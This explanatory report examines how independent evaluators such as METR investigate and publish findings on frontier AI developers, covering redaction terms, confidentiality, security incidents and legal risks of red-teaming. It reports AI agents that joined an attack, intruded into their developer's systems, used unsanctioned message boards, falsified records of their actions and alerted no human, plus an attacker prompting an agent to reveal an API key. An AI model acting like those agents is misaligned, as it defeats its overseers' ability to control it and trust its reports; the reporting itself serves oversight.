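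The next day METR agreed to do a narrower investigation at OpenAI. METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked on it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They described the process in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free model access that METR valued at roughly $400,000.

The agreement limited the authors to seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. Six of the questions resembled ones in METR's July proposals. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question is reasonable, though a "yes" would also be convenient for OpenAI.

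The authors could not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the unsanctioned message boards its agents had used in training since May and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

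These limits restrict publication as much as redactions do, because an evaluator can't report findings on questions it wasn't allowed to investigate. This agreement did let the authors describe the scope and terms of their work, so readers know what the work didn't cover.

#### Access over three visits

OpenAI had planned for the authors to spend two days at its offices, ending on 31 July. It gave them a copy of the agents' messages and a set of transcripts it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On 3 August, METR proposed a broader set of data but was willing to continue without it, as long as the report clearly described what was missing. OpenAI preferred to continue because collecting everything would take substantially longer. It invited the authors back on 5 and 6 August so they could ask how it had put the existing data together.

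The gap was large. METR took a random sample of messages and tried to find the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages about the attack, it could trace only three to agents in the roughly 285 transcripts it had by then. METR warned in the draft it sent on 7 August that it could be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then offered a more complete set.

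During the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, the authors received about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. They estimated that they could then see a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board during the week of the attack.

The new data changed the findings. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified the record of their own actions. The authors also realised that a term used throughout the messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was an agent's name. A report based on the first visit would have missed the falsified records.

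METR probably benefited here because it had insisted on describing the gaps. OpenAI could have let the second draft go ahead, but readers of the published report would then have been warned that the investigators had seen only a minority of the relevant activity.

The authors never got to test the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The shutdown may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the experiments METR had called for in July.

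#### Redactions and edits

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the high-level scope and terms. Almost everything an investigator learns inside a company is non-public, so OpenAI could in theory have removed nearly every finding. The main safeguard, compared with an arrangement that requires the company's approval to publish, was that the authors could still have published what remained and told readers that important information was missing.

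The authors and OpenAI tried to agree on how to describe each redaction. If they had failed to agree about something important, the authors would have told readers in a statement at the front of the report. Instead, the authors wrote there that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted.

OpenAI gave intellectual property as the reason for most of the marked redactions. It removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, part of an agent's name, and details of how METR estimated the amount of missing activity. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others in curly brackets.

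OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the authors responded by correcting errors and editing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The last redactions and edits arrived on 24 August. METR published the report two days later, at the same time as OpenAI published its own report on the incident. The authors had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, although it drew partly on their work.

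As in METR's pilot, the authors admitted that their need for good relationships with companies had affected their judgment calls, though they stood by their conclusions. This time they also worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. Curly brackets show readers where a paraphrase replaces words that OpenAI withheld, but readers can't tell whether the authors toned down a sentence to protect the relationship.

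On the forum LessWrong, some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* thought these terms disqualified it as an independent report. One argued that OpenAI had "broad editorial control" and could punish criticism by refusing access next time. They also wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Another thought the team was far too small and its questions too narrow. A third replied that OpenAI had at least let the authors return twice when they didn't have sufficient data.

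The contract gave OpenAI a lot of power over what METR could publish, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have used all of it. METR still reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack and that many knew it was outside their task. METR also reported that it found none that had alerted a human.

### The September promises and the October negotiations

In September, the companies appeared to promise evaluators much more freedom. Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported. OpenAI also said that developers and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing, and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Evaluators would control their findings, but developers could protect sensitive information, so it is unclear what would happen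 when a finding contains such information.

Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter that month. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide, it also argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with it.

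Protection from retaliation matters even when an evaluator fully controls its text. If Northfield can end the relationship after one harsh report, the evaluator has a reason to soften its reports even if no clause requires it to. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that companies' control over access gives them leverage over what evaluators report. The White House accord that the companies signed in late September offers little protection because it includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how developers should conduct it.

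In October, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The two people said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. A later Reuters story, carried by CNA, reported that Anthropic had become more open in the negotiations. Neither account explains why Anthropic changed its position or describes a similar change at OpenAI.

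Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions with evaluators. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other.

OpenAI denied that it was seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This practice closely matches the terms of the Hugging Face investigation. Even if the denial is accurate, then, OpenAI could still remove most of a report.

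Reuters did not name the company whose contract it saw, but technology companies routinely use similar clauses. These can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such a clause barely restricts a supplier that installs software, because it rarely needs to publish what it learned. But an evaluator's job is to inform others, and if its finding consists mostly of confidential information, the clause works much like a requirement that the developer approve publication.

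According to Reuters, the companies feared that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. Control over publication addresses only the first fear, because a right to edit the report would not stop an evaluator from privately passing secrets to a competitor.

To address the second fear, the parties discussed stopping evaluators from working inside two developers at once and having the developer's employees observe the evaluators' work. Observers could affect what evaluators learn, and so what they can publish. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

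Even without a right of approval, a developer can delay publication by sending comments slowly and asking for another round. METR's request for timely publication addresses this problem, which the other terms leave open. A warning about a model's behaviour is much less useful if it appears after the company has replaced the model. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's final rounds took only days.

### The terms Anthropic announced

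The day after METR made its proposals, Anthropic announced its three tiers of access and kept a right of approval only in the first. CNA reported that evaluators in the second tier can publicly challenge the redactions Anthropic requires. METR has similar rights in the third tier, and Anthropic can't veto its findings on risks, incidents or company practices.

Anthropic and METR agreed in advance on the categories of information that Anthropic may redact, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. If METR thinks Anthropic has cut too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the content. The categories include some details of model architecture, according to CNA. Clubic adds that Anthropic generally withholds architecture details from METR, but tries to share them after internal approval when the stakes justify it.

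| Arrangement | Can the company block the report? | What can it remove? | What can the evaluator tell readers about redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four developers | No, but it could withdraw before approving the use of its information | Any of its own non-public information | METR mentioned those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Not outright | Any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms | Whether important information was missing, in agreed wording where possible |
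| Anthropic, first tier | Yes | Anything, by withholding approval | No right reported |
| Anthropic, second tier | No | Passages covered by its redaction rights | That it disagrees with a redaction |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | No | Passages in narrow categories fixed in advance | That it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing the content |

As written, METR's new terms are the best for an evaluator that wants to publish unfavorable findings. If Northfield had accepted them, it could probably have removed the name of its training method, but not the fact that its staff had known about the problem.

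The first tier, which requires Anthropic's approval to publish, is harder to defend. Anthropic says new evaluators need time to learn how its models operate. That is a good reason to let it correct their mistakes, but it could do that by commenting on reports before publication. Requiring approval also lets it block a report that is correct. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish a report, and what the report says may influence whether Anthropic requires approval for SecureBio's next one.

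The third tier also depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories. In METR's November review of research acceleration, Anthropic kept the conclusion but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. That review began before the embedded arrangement, so it doesn't show how the new terms work. But if the agreed categories include training and compute data, which Anthropic considers commercially sensitive, Anthropic could redact a future report in much the same way.

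### When a trade secret is also evidence of risk

The companies are right that some findings would be dangerous to publish in full. If SecureBio discovered that a model could help someone past a difficult step in making a pathogen, describing the model's answer would also help people trying to make one. Most people would need only an expert's conclusion, not the details. Incident reports raise a similar problem. The Hugging Face report omits, by its authors' choice, search terms that would have named outside services not yet publicly connected to the incident.

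Even so, protecting dangerous details rarely requires hiding a whole finding. METR has announced that the three-week tests of agent monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI found new vulnerabilities in both companies' systems. Customers and officials can learn from this that the monitoring had weaknesses without learning how to exploit them.

Some trade secrets can be separated from findings in the same way. A redaction could hide how Northfield's training method works but leave in the warning that its staff ignored, which matters more for judging the company. A developer that cites intellectual property to remove a fact like that is more likely to be worried about embarrassment or liability.

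The main model in the Hugging Face incident is a harder case. An investigator would want to know how OpenAI trained it, because the same method could produce the same behaviour in other models. A competitor would want to know too, because the method produced an unusually persistent agent. OpenAI redacted part of this information, and METR could not have published a useful explanation of the cause without some of it.

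OpenAI said that it had never intended to release the model, but the model could still have influenced products that people use, for example if OpenAI had trained other models on data this one generated. METR noted that investigating this was out of scope. If METR had been able to answer "yes" or "no", customers would have learned something important and competitors very little. The limits on METR's questions are therefore harder to justify here than the redactions.

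Secrecy hinders readers most when experts could reasonably disagree about what the evidence means. If an evaluator reports that a company failed to read an alert, readers don't need to see the alert. But METR's finding on research acceleration depended on how METR weighed ambiguous evidence that outside critics could not fully see.

One possible remedy is to let a second evaluator examine the same private evidence under the same duty of confidentiality, which would give readers another expert's opinion without requiring the company to publish its data. More people would see the confidential evidence, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that technical measures and safeguards from other industries can probably manage the security problems of greater access.

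A second opinion would still leave open who decides whether a redaction is justified. Under the terms that Reuters and METR describe, the developer redacts the text and the evaluator can at most object in public. None of the accounts mentions a neutral person who could read the passage and order the company to restore it. An evaluator that relies on the same company for its next assignment has to decide whether one missing paragraph is worth a public argument.

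## How evaluators keep the information they receive secret

Redaction keeps a developer's secrets out of a published report, but the evaluator still has the unredacted version. Anyone who broke into METR's files might, for example, find the passages of agents' reasoning that OpenAI kept out of the Hugging Face report. Before sharing such material, a developer will want to know how the evaluator stores it and who will be told about it.

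### From receipt to deletion

METR outlined its confidentiality rules on 17 February 2026. It assigns information to one of six levels, from public to "internally siloed", which only people on a particular project may see. The outline doesn't name the levels in between. The system covers METR's funding, policy work and relationships with developers as well as the models it tests. METR shares its own test methods more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of that work.

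Suppose Northfield, the invented developer, sends an unreleased model to an evaluator that follows METR's rules. The evaluator gives the model an animal codename, such as METR's example "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even with colleagues who know which model it is, and say "playful-panda lab" instead of Northfield. Only the researchers on the project can send the model requests or read its answers. They work in a secret copy of the evaluator's code, so colleagues can't guess from a change in the shared version that a new model has arrived.

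If Northfield also hands over its incident report, the file carries its confidentiality level as a prefix, and staff can't share it externally unless someone explicitly marks it for sharing. METR encrypts certain sensitive documents so that only authorised devices can open them. For most services, staff must log in from a preapproved device with a phishing-resistant method. METR also controls which programs and browser extensions staff can run, and its monitoring software escalates any alert that nobody resolves within 12 hours.

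Software can do little to prevent leaks in conversation, so new METR employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews. METR warns them about easy mistakes, such as putting a revealing name in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room display, or betting on a prediction market about something they may have inside knowledge of. Even saying that METR doesn't have access to a model can reveal confidential information. If an employee denies having access to three companies' models and declines to comment on a fourth, the listener can guess the answer. METR therefore gives staff standard replies. It also keeps a log of slips and near misses.

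METR's staff may use only public information when they comment on developers. Outside official communications, METR also asks them to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no lab is close to being able to do a certain task. These rules can leave the public misinformed, because the people who know most about unreleased models often can't correct false claims about them.

METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* describes formal procedures for retaining and disposing of data. METR wipes devices before reusing or discarding them and closes a departing employee's access within three days. It also lists "short data retention" among the methods it has used to protect partners' sensitive data, but that is not a promise to delete a particular file by a particular date. Fast deletion isn't always desirable. If Northfield disputed a finding a year later, an evaluator that had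 destroyed the transcripts could not recheck the finding or show the transcripts to a second evaluator.

### What the SOC 2 report certifies

A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, on how an organisation protects the data it handles. METR's report is Type 1, which means it assesses the design of controls at a single date, 1 August 2025. The auditor, Insight Assurance, signed it in December 2025.

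Insight Assurance concluded that the controls were suitably designed to give reasonable assurance that METR would meet its security commitments. That conclusion assumed that the controls worked and that Amazon Web Services, which hosts METR's platform, met its own responsibilities. For example, the auditor could find that closing a departing employee's access within three days was a suitable rule without checking whether METR had always followed it. Auditors test that over a period of months for a Type 2 report.

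The audit covered METR's main platform for running evaluations. It excluded Amazon's services, developers' sandboxes (separate test environments) and other accounts not used for live work. The auditor assessed METR only on security and gave no opinion on whether it met the separate confidentiality criteria in the same framework, although the two categories overlap considerably and METR's description of its system mentions codenames and silos.

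A developer could reasonably treat the report as evidence that METR had designed sensible protections, but would need other evidence that staff followed them.

### The two incidents of 2026

METR (2026) disclosed on 31 August that outsiders had targeted it twice that year. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app that AI had largely written. The researcher had put the server behind a Google login, but a flaw in the app silently disabled the login and left the server open for several days. An attacker found the server and got an API key by prompting one of the agents to reveal it.

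Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume credits worth about $600,000. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so the figure is their commercial value and not a direct loss, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing and produce many odd errors, and because it received no bill for the credits. It also had no way to cap spending on the key.

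The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive material. METR revoked the researcher's access, replaced the exposed credentials and alerted the developer. It has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials on outside machines, and it now reviews the security of apps before researchers put them online. The SOC 2 audit appears not to have covered the personal server, so even a Type 2 audit with the same scope might have missed the problem.

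The second incident was potentially more serious, though the attackers seem to have obtained nothing. In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to frontier models. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its public systems and tried to phish its staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally let outsiders query a database through its public transcript viewer, and a bug could have let them read unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain only material from non-sensitive models, but METR had put some sensitive data in it by mistake.

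An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty. METR had taken the faulty service offline during its initial response to the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. The hackers had probed the service in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. They would also have had to identify the sensitive transcripts and download them without triggering an error, which METR considers highly unlikely.

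METR sorts company data into four categories, which show how far each incident reached.

| Category | What it includes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts METR has released | Already public |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results about public models; keys to those models | An attacker used a key in March; METR exposed unpublished results in May |
| Sensitive model access | Results from private models; hidden chains of thought; keys to models without safeguards | METR exposed some model output in May but believes the attackers did not read it |
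| Highly sensitive information | Architecture, training, release dates and internal incidents | METR believes the attackers did not reach any |

Northfield's incident report would belong in the last category. The reassurance about the top two categories comes from METR and from Calif, a security firm working for METR that made its own assessment of the March theft. METR also showed its post to several AI companies before publishing it and made minor wording changes.

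After the May incident, METR moved its public applications to a separate environment so that a mistake there could not expose internal data. It also hired a security lead and began monitoring for unusual use of its keys. These changes should help, but silos still depend on staff putting files in the right place, which did not happen with the database. A smaller evaluator might also struggle to pay for similar protection. METR reported in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months.

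### Observers and exclusivity

Developers worry that an evaluator's embedded staff might take secrets to a competitor, which did not happen in either incident. METR's embedded team uses Anthropic's hardware, so much of what it sees may never need to enter METR's systems. But the team will still remember some of it after the project ends. In October, a source described to Reuters two safeguards against this risk: observers from the developer's staff, and a bar on working at two developers at once.

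An observer could stop an evaluator from copying a file outside the agreed scope, and could explain confusing data. But an observer in interviews could discourage staff from contradicting the company, and couldn't make the evaluator forget what staff said. A better approach would be to log which files evaluators open on the developer's computers and let them interview staff alone, as METR has proposed.

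OpenAI has found other ways to control what employees tell evaluators. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase of embedded evaluations, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment.

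Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it may suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. This reduces the risk that Apollo will publish a mistake or a secret an employee let slip. But an employee who disagrees with the company's account may never get to speak to Apollo, and if they do, Apollo may not be able to publish what they say.

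OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property or security, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Withholding information prevents an evaluator from leaking it but leaves gaps in the evidence, though Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

How difficult exclusivity would be for evaluators depends on whether it applied to individuals or to whole organisations. If it applied to individuals, METR could send one team to Anthropic and another to OpenAI, and use its existing silos to keep the two companies' information separate. METR would need more people, which is not easy for an organisation that had about 30 staff when the auditor examined it in 2025.

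In August, METR was studying Anthropic's research acceleration while members of its staff were at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. An exclusivity rule that applied to organisations and covered this kind of work would have forced METR to drop or delay one of the two projects. It would also have ruled out METR's pilot with four developers at once.

Developers have reason to worry about an evaluator that works for several of them. One break-in could expose secrets from all of them, and the evaluator might inadvertently use one company's ideas when advising another. But requiring an evaluator to work for only one developer at a time would make it more dependent on that developer. It also wouldn't stop the evaluator from moving to a rival when the contract ended, unless the contract imposed a waiting period.

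Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to have required organisations to work with only one of them. METR is embedded at Anthropic and is also one of OpenAI's four assessors, alongside Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Its assessments at OpenAI will focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Finding a different specialist for each developer would be difficult, since two of the leading companies have already chosen the same one for some of their most sensitive work.

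### Leaks from the developers' own staff

Evaluators are a small fraction of the people who know a developer's secrets, and employees can leak them too. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept oral communications, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

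The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage or stolen trade secrets, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The following week, in November, they told the court that one of his devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and that his computer contained trade-secret material. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove illusory. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that the judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and that prosecutors have since asked the court to revoke it. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

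In another case, The Indian Express reported that a jury convicted a former Google employee in January 2026 over the theft of thousands of pages about the company's AI technology. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone there with access to its code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories. If the five people are right, OpenAI could protect more of its secrets by restricting what its own engineers can see than by having someone watch six evaluators.

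## Researchers who work without an evaluator's contract

Most researchers who study frontier models have received no confidential files from developers. They use the same released products as everyone else, but they need an account, which the developer can close.

Some researchers avoid this problem by studying models that anyone can download and run on their own machines. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) gave this as the reason Meta's Llama models were popular for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. But testing Llama reveals little about ChatGPT or Claude.

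### What the terms of service forbid

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether Northfield's released chatbot will help criminals write phishing emails. She opens an ordinary account and runs a script that sends 5,000 prompts. Many of them are jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. She also tries to make the chatbot reveal the hidden instructions that Northfield gave it. She plans to report the results to Northfield and then publish them.

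If Northfield had copied OpenAI's terms, she would probably have broken them at every step. A July 2026 version of OpenAI's terms for individual users forbids customers from extracting output automatically, bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations", or trying to discover the underlying components of OpenAI's models and systems. These clauses apply equally to her and to someone who wants to send the phishing emails.

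Paying for API access, which lets programs send requests directly, would solve only part of the problem. A June 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for business and API customers forbids extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services", which presumably allows ordinary scripts. But it still bans bypassing safeguards and transferring API keys, so if she lost her own key, she couldn't borrow another university's.

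Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in November 2025. They found that the restrictions varied substantially in strictness and specificity, and created particular complications for security research, computational social science and psychological studies. A team running one experiment on all five companies' models may have to design it around the strictest terms.

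The most likely penalty is a closed account. Under its *Usage Policies*, OpenAI may withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, and customers may appeal. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, although they thought OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests suggested that its image generator produced plagiarised images. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

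Some researchers responded by choosing safer subjects, such as text instead of more provocative images. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway, so it leaves out anyone who gave up the idea and may understate the effect.

### Computer intrusion and circumvention

A researcher who breaches the terms could also face a lawsuit from the company or criminal charges under two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers circumventing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work.

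Neither law clearly fits a jailbreak. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed authorised access merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. The researcher's account entitles her to ask the chatbot questions, which makes a claim against her harder to make. Section 1201 would be hard to apply if the safeguards she bypassed only stopped the model from writing new phishing emails. It would fit better if she bypassed a filter that stopped the model from reproducing novels.

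| What the researcher does | OpenAI-style terms | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Section 1201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends 5,000 prompts by script | Breach from a consumer account, probably not through the API | Weak claim while her account is open | Weak unless she evades a technical limit on access |
| Uses jailbreaks | Breach | Arguable | Arguable if the safeguard protects copyrighted work |
| Extracts hidden instructions | Probably a breach | Stronger, because Northfield never let customers see them | Arguable if copyright covers the instructions |
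| Opens a new account after a ban | Probably a breach | Stronger still, because Northfield has withdrawn her permission | Depends on how Northfield enforced the ban |

Developers have already made such accusations. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research on its model amounted to hacking, according to Longpre and colleagues. Academics are less obvious targets than a newspaper seeking damages, but they are also less able to pay for a defence. Researchers petitioned for an exemption from Section 1201 to study bias in generative AI, but the Librarian of Congress, who decides on these exemptions, refused it in October 2024.

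The risk of prosecution is lower. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people under the computer-fraud law for good-faith security research, CyberScoop reported. The policy defines such research as testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw while avoiding harm. A jailbreak plausibly qualifies, but a test for political bias may not. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it doesn't protect anyone who generates images that are illegal to create whatever the purpose.

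### The safe-harbour proposal

One of the two commitments that Longpre and colleagues proposed for developers is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who follow the developer's published rules for reporting flaws. The developer would treat their work as authorised under the computer-fraud law, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any of its terms that prohibited the research. Researchers would have to test only the permitted systems, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

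That would protect the phishing researcher from a lawsuit but not from losing her account. The second commitment, a technical safe harbour, would require the developer to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. Suspended researchers could appeal through a transparent process, and the developer couldn't restrict a project on the grounds that its results might hurt the developer's interests.

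A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so under the paper's proposal the legal promise would depend on what a person did. Someone who sold the phishing emails would have broken the rules and lost the protection. This works less well for accounts, because a developer has to decide whether to block suspicious prompts before it knows what the user will do with the answers. The paper therefore suggests letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse of their keys. That seems workable, although developers could still choose only friendly institutions.

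In 2024, Meta and Anthropic offered safe harbours for conventional security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Such a promise gives little protection to a researcher whose findings embarrass the company.

In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors still thought the scope was ambiguous. OpenAI continues to encourage responsible vulnerability research and pay for reports of security flaws. But its 2026 terms for individual users still ban bypassing safeguards, so a careful researcher would want written confirmation that her project was covered.

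Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) took the argument to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research. Industry has since tried to fill the gap. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws, launched standard terms for companies that want to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems. These terms build on its existing ones for security research. If a researcher and a company disagree about good faith under the existing terms, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* refers them to common research practice, which is fairer than leaving the decision to the company. The AI terms protect researchers only from companies that adopt them.

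Developers have promised more in Europe. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter promise to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including chains of thought and versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not disrupting the service or endangering the public. Developers normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

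These promises resemble the 2024 proposal, except that developers publish criteria and assess applications for access, and the ban on retaliation appears to cover only the people they accept. The ban may not protect the phishing researcher, who never applied.

### Anthropic's pilot with conversation data

Even a researcher with complete legal protection couldn't find out how people use a model by testing it, because the developer has those records. Researchers can instead study conversations collected elsewhere without the developer's permission. MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, which combined 24,521 conversations from seven earlier research datasets, covering 5,000 users and 52 models. However, Anthropic argues that public datasets lean towards casual use.

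In 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR study records of Claude conversations without reading them. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic says in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* that it believes these are the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. It chose groups it already knew and trusted, and has since invited other researchers to register their interest.

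The teams wrote questions, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point. Claude read every conversation and answered the questions. Anthropic's software counted the answers to multiple-choice questions and grouped similar open-ended answers, and Claude described each group. The software dropped any group with too few conversations or accounts. The researchers received only the descriptions and totals.

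Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes how the company's staff helped the teams phrase their questions, and how its lawyers and privacy staff reviewed the final versions. Other staff then checked every open-ended group before sharing the results. The teams had about 60 days to analyse the data and send Anthropic a first write-up.

The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people violate its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Otherwise the teams could publish findings inconvenient for the company, whereas its first-tier evaluators need approval to publish at all. A company could abuse the accuracy ground by calling a conclusion it disliked inaccurate. Anthropic says the corrections it requested concerned descriptions of how its tool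 works.

#### What the teams found

The Stanford team has published its study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), on how much was at stake in the tasks people brought to Claude. The team classed a task as consequential if, for example, it affected people outside the user's organisation or was difficult to undo. Of the conversations they could assess, 44% were consequential and another 12% were high-stakes, such as those involving contracts with legal liability. In legal and financial guidance, about 24% were high-stakes.

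The figure is about 37% of all Claude conversations, so Anthropic's summary of it as over half is too high. The 56% excludes the 34% of conversations that had no task to assess.

The team also found that people led the work in 72% of conversations, with Claude assisting. About half of the conversations involved some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. Conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones. The data excluded business customers and Anthropic's agent products, where people may hand over much more of the work.

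The other two teams had released only early results by the start of December. Oxford found that users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. METR studied Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by comparing how long tasks took using different models to Claude's guesses of how long they would have taken without AI. It found that newer models seemed to save more time.

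#### Whether Claude's answers are right

All of these findings depend on Claude having read the conversations correctly, which the teams couldn't check. The Stanford team tested its questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each question, the researchers labelled ten conversations by hand and compared their labels with Claude's. The labels matched only 56% of the time at first, so the team rewrote the questions until the labels matched for all ten conversations.

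That is weak evidence, because the team tuned the questions to the same conversations it used to test them. Even with ten new conversations, a model that was wrong a fifth of the time would get a perfect score about one time in ten. The team then ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the answers were spread across the categories, from 0 (all in one category) to 1 (equally spread). The question about stakes scored 0.75. Claude therefore sorted the conversations into different groups on that question, but it could still have put many of them in the wrong group.

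Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. It removed all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected the wording was at fault. It also warns that Claude tends to overstate problems when judging its own behaviour, for instance by describing ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy".

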